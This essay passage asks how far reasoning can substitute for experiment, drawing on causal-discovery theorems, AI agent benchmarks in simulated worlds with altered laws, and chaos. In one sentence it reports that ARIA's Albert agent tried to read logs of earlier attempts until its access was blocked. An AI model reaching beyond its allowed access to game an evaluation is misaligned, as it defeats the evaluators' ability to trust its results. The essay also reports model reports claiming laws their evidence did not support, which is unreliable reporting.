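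titotal had also played a trick. The post's sample pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made without Newton's gravity or Einstein's. If a picture can look right without either theory, then a real photograph that looks much the same probably contains little evidence about them. Real light might leave traces that the graphics lack, though another commenter doubted that an ordinary camera would pick them up.

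Yudkowsky's defenders also pointed out that he had claimed only that relativity would be under consideration, whereas titotal had read him as saying that the film would make Newton's gravity probable. One commenter thought it plausible that relativity is the simpler of the two theories. titotal conceded that it might be the simplest for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, but not for a machine with three pictures. The defence is right, but it makes the claim nearly trivial, because Solomonoff induction already considers relativity before the film starts.

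### Questions that more data cannot answer

A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would single out its true value. The mass of the Sun is not identifiable from the orbits of the planets alone. A planet's acceleration is *GM*/*r*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Sun's mass and *r* is the planet's distance from the Sun. If *G* were half as large and every mass twice as large, every orbit would be the same. More observations of the orbits would therefore give *GM* more precisely but would not separate *G* from *M*. Cavendish could separate them because he measured the gravitational pull of lead weights whose mass he knew.

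Philosophers say that data like these orbits *underdetermine* the theory. Yudkowsky mocks a careless version of this argument in *Einstein's Speed*. He imagines another Earth whose physicists reach general relativity only after inventing a series of "ethereal" corrections, and who insist that nobody could have found it from Mercury's orbit because many ad hoc theories fit that orbit too. Preferring short theories answers them well, because most ad hoc theories are longer. But it doesn't help with the Sun's mass, since the rival values are equally simple, and it often doesn't help with cause and effect.

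### Three structures with the same correlations

Suppose that researchers measure inflammation (*X*), the level of a protein (*Y*) and the speed of tumour growth (*Z*) in a large number of patients. They find a correlation of 0.8 between *X* and *Y*, 0.5 between *Y* and *Z*, and 0.4 between *X* and *Z*. Among patients with the same protein level, inflammation and growth are unrelated. Three causal structures fit these results perfectly:

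| Structure | Meaning | Effect of setting *Y* on *X* | Effect of setting *Y* on *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* → *Y* → *Z* | inflammation raises the protein, which speeds growth | none | changes |
| *X* ← *Y* ← *Z* | growth raises the protein, which causes inflammation | changes | none |
| *X* ← *Y* → *Z* | the protein causes both | changes | changes |

A drug that lowers the protein would slow the tumour in two of these cases and have no effect on it in the case where growth comes first. Data from more patients wouldn't help the researchers choose between the structures. Preferring the simplest structure wouldn't help either, because each has two arrows.

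One experiment on *Y* is enough to distinguish these three structures, and Eberhardt (2012) uses them in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* to explain why. When an experimenter sets *Y* at random, its value no longer depends on its usual causes, so the experiment cuts every arrow that points into *Y*. Any variable that still varies with *Y* must be one of its effects.

Structures that imply the same pattern of related and unrelated variables form a *Markov equivalence class*. Passive data can still rule out every structure outside the class. For example, if inflammation and growth both raised the protein (*X* → *Y* ← *Z*), they would be unrelated across all patients but related among patients with the same protein level.

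Eberhardt also discusses a case with five variables. There are 29,281 possible structures without feedback loops, and passive data narrow these to 12. If all 29,281 start out equally probable, finding the right one takes 14.8 bits of information, of which passive data supply 11.2. The other 3.6 have to come from experiments or further assumptions.

### How general the problem is

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues showing that, for almost all causal models, observations alone leave some effects of interventions undetermined.

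Consider again a drug that doctors may have given to the fitter patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients who took it recovered, compared with 40 of 100 who didn't. If everybody took the drug, 80 percent might recover if it works, and 60 percent would if it does nothing. Both explanations fit the figures exactly, and would still fit if a million patients recovered at the same rates.

Watching can also reveal things that experiments miss, according to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For example, someone who always assigns the drug at random never learns which patients the doctors would have given it to.

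The theorem applies to neural networks too. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) explains that for almost any true model, there is a network that reproduces all the passive data perfectly but is wrong about interventions. If somebody already has a diagram of what can affect what, it can supply the missing assumptions and sometimes make the right answer recoverable. Without such assumptions, the theorem implies that passive data leave at least some questions about interventions open, though not necessarily all of them.

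### How many experiments are enough

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many experiments it takes to find every causal arrow among *N* variables. If each experiment can set only one variable, *N* − 1 experiments are always enough and, in the worst case, necessary. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not reduce the worst-case number, so even a superintelligence would need *N* − 1 experiments in that case if it started with no other knowledge.

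Setting many variables at once is far more efficient. Suppose there are eight variables, labelled 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable with a 1 in the first place, the next does the same for the second place, and the last for the third. Any two labels differ somewhere, so for each pair of variables there is an experiment that sets one and leaves the other free. If the free one responds, even after allowing for all the others, there is an arrow to it. If it doesn't, the arrow either points the other way or doesn't exist, and a final round of watching without interfering shows which. Four rounds are therefore enough for eight variables. In general the number is

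log₂ *N* + 1, rounded down.

If an experiment can set at most *k* variables, and *k* is less than half of *N*, the number is (*N*/*k* − 1) + (*N*/2*k*) × log₂ *k*. For 1,024 variables, this gives:

| Variables that one experiment can set | Experiments needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 16 | 191 |
| 512 | 11 |

The labels are fixed in advance, so all eleven experiments could run at the same time.

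These figures assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in how the subjects were selected. They also assume that each experiment is large enough to show without error which variables are related, so a single experiment could require thousands of patients. Living things are full of feedback and hidden causes, and a cell with half its genes set at random would probably die. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that if hidden causes are allowed, *N* experiments on single variables would still suffice, as would 2 log₂ *N* experiments on many variables at once, or 20 experiments for 1,024 variables.

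Eberhardt was less optimistic in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (2013). He described a case where several causal structures remain possible even after exhaustive experimentation, and argued that randomised trials cannot be a gold standard on their own. In *Single-intervention Experiments and Causal Discovery* (2014), Pepinsky quotes Eberhardt's conclusion that the experimenter must either make further assumptions or run a large set of "very demanding experiments", each setting many variables at once.

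What a reasoner already knows can greatly reduce the number of experiments it needs. Eberhardt conjectured that, once passive data are in, the number needed in the worst case depends only on the size of the largest group of variables that are all directly connected to each other by arrows of unknown direction. Hauser and Bühlmann (2012) proved this in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*. If that group has eight members, three experiments are enough, even if there are 1,024 variables altogether.

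Passive data can also show which differences are worth testing. A theorem in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) implies that if two states of a system have different effects, they almost always differ in the passive statistics too. Suppose a machine groups a million pictures of cells by what tends to happen next and finds 20 classes. It then needs to test about one cell from each class instead of all million. The experiments may show that some classes have the same effects, but they will almost never show different effects within a class.

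### Finding causes without experiments

Some sciences have to rely on observation. *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (2025) points out that interventions can be too expensive (as in some drug trials), unethical (as with smoking and lung cancer), or impossible (as in astronomy). Doctors still established that smoking causes lung cancer without assigning anyone to smoke.

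Timing often helps rule out a cause. If the protein rises months before the tumour starts to grow, the growth did not cause the rise. But something else may have caused both, just as falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading before it brings a storm.

The shape of random variation can also reveal the direction of a cause. Eberhardt mentions that passive data can separate the three structures above if each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise that does not follow a bell curve. Suppose *X* is always either 0 or 10, and *Y* is *X* plus a random amount between −1 and 1. Predicting *Y* from *X* produces the same kind of errors whether *X* is 0 or 10. Predicting *X* from *Y* produces errors that depend on *Y*. When *Y* is 9.5, for example, the prediction is always half a unit too low. The errors are independent of the variable used to predict in only one direction, which shows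 that *X* causes *Y*. If *X* and the noise both followed bell curves, the two directions would look the same.

In a *natural experiment*, something other than an experimenter sets the variable. In 1774, more than twenty years before Cavendish's measurements, Nevil Maskelyne used a Scottish mountain, Schiehallion, in place of a lead weight. He measured how far it pulled plumb lines away from vertical on either side. His resulting figure for the Earth's density was about a fifth too low, while Cavendish's was within about 1 percent of the modern value.

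Inheritance provides natural experiments in medicine. Each parent passes on one of two copies of a gene, more or less at random, and a tumour cannot change which one a patient inherited. If a variant raises the level of a protein by 10 units and tumour growth by 2 percent, each unit of protein adds about 0.2 percent to growth. This estimate holds only if the variant affects growth solely through the protein. A superintelligence with access to medical records could look for far more of these natural experiments than human researchers have time for, though it might not find one for every question.

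### Experiments already on record

A machine that has read the scientific literature can already draw on centuries of other people's experiments. The theorems about passive data therefore apply to it only where nobody has run the relevant experiment, and they don't show that it needs a laboratory.

The record can also fail to settle which causal theory is right because different studies measure different things. Researchers may piece a theory together from many studies, perhaps hundreds, with overlapping sets of variables. In *The Problem of Piecemeal Induction*, Mayo-Wilson proves that fundamentally different theories can fit all of those studies, even if every study is completely reliable and as large as anyone likes.

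Suppose a tumour shrinks if exactly one of two genes is switched off, and not otherwise. Each gene is off in half the patients, independently of the other. A study of the first gene finds that tumours shrink in half the patients whether it is on or off, and a study of the second gene finds the same. A third study finds no connection between the two genes. Anyone who read all three would conclude that neither gene matters, though together they determine whether the tumour shrinks. Publishing the patients' full records might solve the problem if somebody had measured both genes and the tumour in the same people. Otherwise a machine could notice that the combination is missing from the literature, but it would need a new study to fill the gap.

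## How AI agents do in simulated worlds with unknown laws

Only a new study can fill a gap like that one, and AI systems can now design studies themselves. How well they do this is hard to measure with real laws of nature, because the strongest models were trained on text about nearly all of them, and models trained only on old text are too weak to discover much. Researchers therefore test models in simulated worlds with invented laws. If a pendulum's period in such a world depends on the mass of its bob, a model that recites the textbook formula gets the wrong answer, so a model that gets the right one must have used the data.

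Simulated worlds are also useful because researchers know the true law, can count every experiment, and can give different models exactly the same evidence. Recall still helps a little. Most invented laws are variations on real ones, so a model that knows physics has a rough idea of which formulas to try.

### The most informative experiment

There is a mathematical limit to how much anyone can learn from one experiment. A reasoner's uncertainty about which law is true, in bits, is

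*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each law and the sum runs over all of them. For *n* equally likely laws, this comes to log₂ *n*. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the amount by which it should reduce this uncertainty on average:

expected information gain = *H* before − average *H* after.

The average weights each possible result by its probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this way of choosing experiments in 1956.

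If the two formulas for the falling stone, *d* = 4.9*t*² and the rival with five brackets, are equally probable, then measuring the fall at three seconds gains no information, because both predict 44.1 metres, while measuring it at six seconds gains one bit, which is enough to decide between them.

If 1,024 laws are equally likely, the uncertainty is 10 bits. A yes-or-no test provides at most one bit, when half the laws predict yes and half predict no. No experimenter, however intelligent, can be sure of identifying the law with fewer than ten such tests. A test with 32 possible outcomes can provide up to five bits by cutting the 1,024 laws to 32, so two such tests may be enough. If noise makes a yes-or-no test give the wrong answer 11 percent of the time, the test provides at most half a bit, so the experimenter needs at least twenty tests on average.

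Someone who checked the laws one at a time would gain about 0.01 bits from the first test and might need 1,023 tests in all, compared with ten if each test split the remaining laws evenly. Anissimov guessed at roughly this ratio in his reply to Kelly. It can be right, but only if such evenly splitting tests exist and the slower experimenter is that inefficient.

Finding the best test takes computing but no laboratory time. With 1,024 laws and 1,000 possible experiments, a machine must calculate about a million predictions. This is the most direct way thinking can replace experiments. But the calculation covers only the laws on the machine's list. If the true law is missing, even ten perfectly chosen tests will lead to a false law or to none.

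### The same laws with and without experiments

In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on the same 44 laws with no observations, with four preset observations, and with experiments the models chose themselves. Twenty of the laws, such as Ohm's law and Kepler's law of orbital periods, come from the history of science. The other 24 come from journal papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' training data reportedly end.

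Each law also has an altered version with the same inputs and units. One alteration makes the force between two electric charges weaken with distance instead of distance squared. Another replaces a variable in a recent formula with its square. The simulators add no random noise.

In the main task, the model is told which quantities it can set and which it can measure, and must submit a formula. When it chooses its own experiments, it must first state at least two hypotheses, its confidence in each, and the measurement each predicts. It can stop experimenting once its confidence in one hypothesis passes a threshold.

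Zhao and colleagues score the formulas by two standards. A formula meets the weak standard if all its predictions on a hidden set of inputs are within a fixed tolerance. To meet the strict standard, it must also match the true formula exactly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the best results overall. The table gives the percentage of its runs that met the weak standard, then the strict one.

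| Laws | No observations | Four preset observations | Experiments of its own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, original | 56.7 / 36.7 | 100 / 66.7 | 100 / 63.3 |
| Historical, altered | 0 / 0 | 20.0 / 0 | 95.0 / 1.7 |
| Recent, original | 23.6 / 0 | 90.3 / 20.8 | 100 / 19.4 |
| Recent, altered | 0 / 0 | 41.7 / 9.7 | 98.6 / 16.7 |

No model got an altered law right without observations. Nothing in the task reveals how the law was changed, so this doesn't show a failure of reasoning. The recent original laws are a better test of reasoning alone. Astra had probably never seen them, yet without any measurements it wrote a formula that predicted well in 17 of 72 runs, though it never found the exact formula.

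When Astra chose its own experiments on the altered recent laws, its strict score rose from 9.7 to 16.7 percent, or from 7 to 12 successes in 72 runs. With so few successes and only three runs for each law, chance could account for much of that rise. By the weak standard, successes rose from 30 to 71, which is far too large an increase for chance to account for much of it.

Most of the other models did worse when they chose. These are the percentages for the altered recent laws:

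| Model | Weak, preset | Weak, own choice | Strict, preset | Strict, own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7 | 98.6 | 9.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.1 | 73.6 | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.2 | 68.1 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29.2 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 27.8 | 22.2 | 9.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 13.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
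| K2-Horizon-375B | 12.5 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 11.1 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

GPT-5.6 Terra lost the most. Nearly all its formulas were wrong, but its explanations of these laws still scored 0.815 out of 1 from the model that graded them. A convincing explanation of a law is therefore poor evidence that a model has found it.

### Better choices or just more data

The preset condition gave each model four observations, while a model that chose its own could take any number. On the altered recent laws, most successful runs took between 9 and 64 observations, and a few of Astra's took more than 256. Astra's higher score may therefore come from having more data rather than from choosing it well.

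Zhao and colleagues also compared the two conditions at eight observations. On the altered recent laws, Astra met the weak standard in 65.3 percent of runs with preset observations, but in only 30.6 percent when it chose its own. This comparison is unfair to the runs in which Astra chose, because they counted as successes only if it had submitted its answer by the eighth observation. If it had the right formula but was still checking it, the run counted as a failure. The lower figure therefore may not mean that Astra chooses badly. Making it answer after eight observations would be a cleaner test.

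A model needs little evidence to identify a law once it knows the candidates. In an easier version of the task, the model receives a formula that contains both the original law and the altered one, and has to find out which is in force. Astra solved more than 95 percent of the recent cases after one observation, but needed many more observations to identify the same laws without being given the candidates.

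The models probably have enough data. A noiseless reading with three significant digits can provide about ten bits of information, so four readings could in principle single out one law among a trillion, if the laws predict different readings. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that the models are limited by the relations they infer, not by the evidence they collect. In 48 percent of its failures, Astra did not recover the exact equation, and the strongest models tended to fit polynomials instead of looking for a physical idea. A polynomial can match a law closely over the measured range and be badly wrong beyond it, as the rival formula for the falling stone is at six seconds.

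Zhao and colleagues attribute the very low strict scores on altered historical laws to familiarity, since a model that has learned Ohm's law well may keep proposing it. That is plausible, but they altered the historical and recent laws by different methods, so the altered historical laws may have been harder to find. Familiarity also did little harm among the recent laws once Astra could experiment, since it found the exact formula almost as often for altered laws as for original ones.

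### Worlds with something hidden in them

In SciGame, the model knows from the start which quantities matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) leaves some of them out of the description. It has 22 flat worlds in which particles move under unusual forces. In one world, the force fades quickly with distance, and in another, a steady drift carries everything the same way. Some worlds contain invisible particles.

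A model has up to 16 rounds. In most worlds, it chooses the starting positions and speeds of test particles and when to measure them, then gets back their paths with about 5 percent noise. At the end, it submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts the motion. To pass, the model needs a program error below 10 percent and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for its explanation, which another language model grades against a rubric written by people.

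Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the eleven models. It passed half the worlds with five attempts at each, but only 26 percent with one. GPT-5.5 passed 36 percent with five attempts and 22 percent with one, and none of the others passed more than about 9 percent even with five. Counting the best of five attempts is generous, but less so than it seems, because a scientist with five theories, one of them right, needs only a little over two more bits of evidence to identify it.

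Both leading models failed every run in four of the eleven public worlds, including two with hidden structure. One of those two contains ten invisible sources of gravity, like the dark matter that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies, and no model proposed in any run that they existed. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In another world, there are three kinds of fixed particle, one of which repels, but in every failed run the model treated them all as one kind. More data of the same sort would not have helped a model that never considered the right kind of law.

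Two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in the same world show how much the choice of experiment matters. The force between two particles in that world is proportional to cos(π*t*/2) at time *t*, so it alternates between attraction and repulsion. In the first run, the model saw that the speeds rose and fell, then took measurements over longer times and found the law. In the second, it guessed from the early motion that the force was constant, then tested the guess at shorter and shorter times. The force weakens by only about 1 percent in the first tenth of a time unit, which is hard to see through 5 percent noise, but it has reversed after two units. In the short tests, a constant force and the true law predicted almost the same results, so the expected information gain was close to zero.

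Wiemann and colleagues also replaced the experiments each model chose with ones that used random starting positions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with their own experiments. Claude kept improving as it was allowed more rounds, while GPT-5.5's pass rate stopped rising after about four. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well with random experiments as with their own.

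Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the failed predictions in the public worlds by cause. GPT-5.5 failed most often because it didn't consider the right kind of law (9 of 20 cases), and only one of its failures came from a poor choice of experiments. Poor choice of experiments was the most common cause of Claude's failures (8 of 30). Claude was classifying its own mistakes, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

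Noise matters more in some tests than in others. Wiemann and colleagues report that the best models solved about 30 percent of the complex tasks in NewtonBench, an earlier set of 324 tasks with altered physical laws, and that a very small amount of noise halved the models' performance.

### Reasoning from a fixed set of observations

A model might be good at finding a theory even if it is bad at choosing experiments. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) separated these skills by giving the model 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and allowing no experiments. The model had to extract rules from the observations, make those rules precise, predict new cases, and then look for mistakes in its own work.

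Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the test in three worlds. In one, force determines a body's speed instead of its acceleration (*F* = *mv*). Another follows Aristotle's physics, and the last, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas at once. The models passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and none in Decay World. In Decay World they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When a run contained a mistake, the model's own review missed it at least two thirds of the time.

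That last result matters for the thinking-first view, which assumes that a machine can catch its errors without an experiment. Einstein needed two years to find his, while these models had one chance to review their work. Models released since may do better.

Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues tested how much experiments help when the laws are already familiar. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 puzzles in ordinary mechanics, such as where to drop a ball so that a catapult throws another one into a basket. On the two hardest puzzles, the model never succeeded without notes or experiments. Its success rate rose to 19 percent with notes from earlier practice, 45 percent with notes and extra time to reason, and 91 percent when it could also experiment. Better reasoning replaced about half of what experiments could do. The rest depended on details that were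 hard to calculate, because a tiny change in where the ball falls can send the other ball somewhere quite different.

Chandra and colleagues used the same method on two of the DiscoverPhysics worlds. With notes, the explanation score of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 0.58 to 0.92 in one world and from 0.52 to 0.85 in the other. The notes came from earlier attempts at the same kind of world, so they may have contained much of the answer.

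### From a set task to free exploration

Real scientists also have to decide what is worth investigating. Two further tests left more of this to the machine.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes the agency's tests of its system, Albert. Albert uses several copies of a language model. One proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment. Albert had up to 24 hours in each of five invented worlds. Each world had about five hidden rules and three to six simulated instruments.

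Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5, but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the world about cause and effect, it found every rule with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. The scoring was fairly generous, because ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise false rules. In early runs, Albert tried to read the logs of previous attempts, and ARIA had to block its access to them.

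In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and gave it no task except to explore freely and report what it learned. The model could push and throw things and build tools, for up to 100 turns. In 14 of the 15 rooms in their test, LongChang, one physical law is different, but they didn't tell the model that.

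A discovery counted only if the report stated the altered law correctly and the recorded experiments supported it. GPT-6 Astra met both conditions in 16.7 percent of runs, and the other eleven models never did. Claude Opus 5 identified the law almost as often as Astra, in 16.7 percent of runs compared with 19 percent, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence.

In one room, a steady force pushes a red ball north, and any push or throw switches the force off for a while. Astra saw the ball start moving by itself, dropped the test it had planned, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw something similar and carried on with its plan. In another room, red and blue balls changed colour when they collided, either by swapping colours or by each flipping to the other colour. Astra found out which with a single collision between two red balls, because swapping would leave both red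 and flipping would turn both blue.

When Yang and colleagues told Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6 percent. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40. Without the ability to build tools, it made discoveries in only 4.8 percent of runs. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36 percent of the models' reports for claiming a new law or giving an explanation that the experiments did not support.

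### Leaving the choice to a calculation

The language models in these tests mostly chose experiments by judgement. In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) instead used a statistical program that chooses experiments by estimating expected information gain. The language model only proposes possible laws. The program fits each law to the data, gives it a probability, and looks for the experiment where the probable laws' predictions differ most. If even the best law predicts poorly, the language model proposes new ones. This helps when the true law was not on the original list, but only if the language model eventually proposes it.

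Murphy tested the method on simulated chemical reactions with seven adjustable inputs, including temperature, acidity and the amount of enzyme. The method started with 3 measurements and chose 22 more. On average, it needed substantially fewer experiments to reach a given accuracy than LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier system that combines a language model with a program that searches for formulas. After 15 experiments on one complicated reaction, its error was 0.033, compared with 0.750 for the earlier system. An error under 0.05 counted as a pass. The method did worse than the earlier system on a reaction with a different kind of law, with an error of 0.115 compared with 0.018.

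The method also predicted the blood sugar of 30 simulated diabetic patients better than the alternatives did, after six experiments on each. In a third test, it had ten experiments to learn how a simulated nerve cell responds to electric pulses. Murphy compared different ways of analysing the results of these same ten experiments. For one type of cell, allowing for random behaviour inside the cell cut the error from 7.41 to 0.38.

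The language model in these tests was GPT-5.6 Luna, which did worse in SciGame when it chose its own experiments. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that choosing experiments poorly is one of the easier weaknesses to fix. A calculation can choose the experiments once somebody has supplied the right candidates.

### What the simulators make easy

Present models are evidently better at fitting a law to data than at suspecting that they are missing something, but this may change. GPT-5.4 passed less than 1 percent of the DiscoverPhysics worlds on a single attempt, and its successor, GPT-5.5, passed 22 percent. Astra's score on SciGame is already nearly the maximum by the weak standard, which leaves little room to measure anything more capable. The failures of present models are therefore poor evidence about the limits of a superintelligence.

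High scores would be poor evidence too, because all these worlds are far simpler than the real one. Their laws are short, and many differ from a known formula by only one or two changes. A machine that already knows the formula may need only a few bits of information to find the change, whereas nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe what keeps a particular tumour growing. All the worlds except LongChang also supply working instruments. Models in SciGame don't have to protect or check theirs, as Cavendish did when he shielded his balance from draughts and tested it for magnetism.

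The simulators also return their results immediately. If each observation in SciGame were a cell culture that took a week, the successful runs with 9 to 64 observations would have taken from two months to more than a year. Even a superintelligence that ran its tests one after another would need ten weeks for the ten yes-or-no tests that separate 1,024 laws. If it could choose all ten in advance, as with the experiments on labelled variables, it could run them in the same week.

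## Replacing experiment with calculation

The simulated worlds in the last section gave results immediately because somebody had already programmed their laws. Physicists also know the laws that govern ordinary matter on Earth, including air, metals and proteins. With enough computing, a superintelligence could in principle calculate the results of many experiments instead of running them. Whether this works in practice depends on how much computing the calculation takes and how fast its errors grow.

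### Games and proofs

Calculation works best where the rules describe a system completely, as they do in chess. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search used those estimates to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's move choices and the game's final result more closely. This improved later searches, which in turn produced better training examples. AlphaZero trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing 44 million games. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

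The rules of chess fit on a page and already determine the best moves, but finding them takes calculation. Epiplexity measures this kind of structure. AlphaZero needed no outside data because a game of chess inside a computer is a real game of chess, whereas a simulated cell is only a model and may behave differently from a real one.

Mathematics has the same advantage. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents sent each other almost 5 million messages, and the computing cost several million dollars. Another model spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture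 about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Neither proof required any measurements. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a model can propose thousands of flawed arguments and Lean will reject them all, so the search runs as fast as the computers do. People still have to confirm that the program proved the statement they meant. A proof can also establish other results without further observation. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* notes that many published results depended on assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them became theorems once the proof was complete.

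Both proofs drew on human work. Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the strategy behind the Navier-Stokes proof, and Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis before Claude, in his words, "far outpaced" him. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude, building on decades of published research, could show that at least 67.2 percent of the relevant zeros obey the hypothesis, up from 41.6 percent. The human contribution was also reasoning, so it doesn't weaken the claim that thinking is enough in mathematics.

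The Navier-Stokes result also shows a limit of that claim. OpenAI proved that the equations allow part of a fluid to reach infinite speed. But the equations treat water as smooth at every scale, while real water is made of molecules, so the proof has no immediate practical consequences, according to Quanta Magazine. A proof shows what follows from the equations, but somebody still has to measure real fluids to find out how closely the equations describe them.

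### Robots trained in simulation

Robots are a harder case than chess because their simulators are good but imperfect. Engineers can run thousands of copies of a simulated robot and give a controller years of practice in a few days. The real robot's friction, motors and joints will differ slightly from the simulated ones, so engineers often vary these properties at random during training, hoping that the range includes the real robot's values.

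In 2025 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the chip company Nvidia described a method called ASAP for teaching a humanoid robot athletic movements, such as a basketball player's jump shot. They first trained controllers entirely in simulation, but the controllers followed the movements less accurately on the real robot. The researchers then recorded what the real robot did, trained a neural network to correct the simulator, and continued training the controllers in the corrected version. Making the recordings overheated the motors and damaged two robots, which limited the data the team could collect, so they corrected only the ankles, 4 of the robot's 23 joints. The robot then followed the movements more closely, though still imperfectly.

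Kelly had argued that someone must always check a simulation against the real thing. That was true here, but the check took far less robot time than learning the movements on the real robot would have. The team used its experiments to measure the simulator's errors and did nearly all the practice in simulation.

### Errors that keep doubling

In some systems, even a perfect simulator soon goes wrong if the starting measurements are slightly off. A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially:

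error after time *t* = initial error × e^(λ*t*),

where λ is the growth rate. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the most that the user can tolerate, so

useful forecast time ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error).

If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately then extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. Adding another 20 days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones.

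The atmosphere is less kind than this formula, because small features have errors that grow faster than those of large ones. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains an argument by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Errors in the position of a large storm system double about every three days, those in individual clouds double faster, and those in the eddies inside a cloud faster still. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes brings in smaller features, and if their errors grow twice as fast, the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. Even endless halving gives only

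7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

By this argument, any initial error, however small, limits the forecast to about two weeks. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the limit follows from the equations of fluid flow, but detailed simulations also suggest a limit. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* puts the range of skilful forecasts at around 10 days and finds that starting measurements ten times as good would add up to five more days. *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* reduced the initial uncertainty in 12 real cases by up to a thousandfold. This added four to five days in total, compared with the 20 given by the formula, and nearly all of the gain came from the first tenfold reduction.

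### Chaos and superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) concluded that even a machine of unlimited intelligence could not make long-range predictions of chaotic systems, because small errors grow exponentially. Instruments have finite precision, and heat and quantum effects add uncertainties that no amount of thinking removes. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by only the same fixed amount of time.

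Pinball shows how quickly this can happen. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives a figure for how fast uncertainty about the ball's position grows, which is about fivefold each time it hits a disk. If the uncertainty starts at the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is

5^12 × 10^−10 metres ≈ 2.4 centimetres,

about the size of the ball.

*You can't predict a game of pinball* infers from the ball's unpredictability that there is a limit to how well anyone can play. A commenter objected that the unpredictability of a ball with no player isn't evidence about a player's skill. The conclusion indeed doesn't follow, because a player can correct the ball's course with the flippers when it comes back. Someone who regains control every few bounces never has to predict twelve bounces ahead, but they do have to look at the ball again for each correction. A superintelligence could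 therefore often control a chaotic system that it could not predict, as long as it kept watching and acted at the system's own pace. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues similarly that these limits are real but would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting people.

Many experiments also measure only averages. July's average rainfall in Paris is easy to predict, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Similarly, a drug developer wants to know what share of patients will recover, which may be predictable even if the motion of each molecule in a patient is not. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In more complicated systems, though, the statistics can change unpredictably or depend on how the system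 started.

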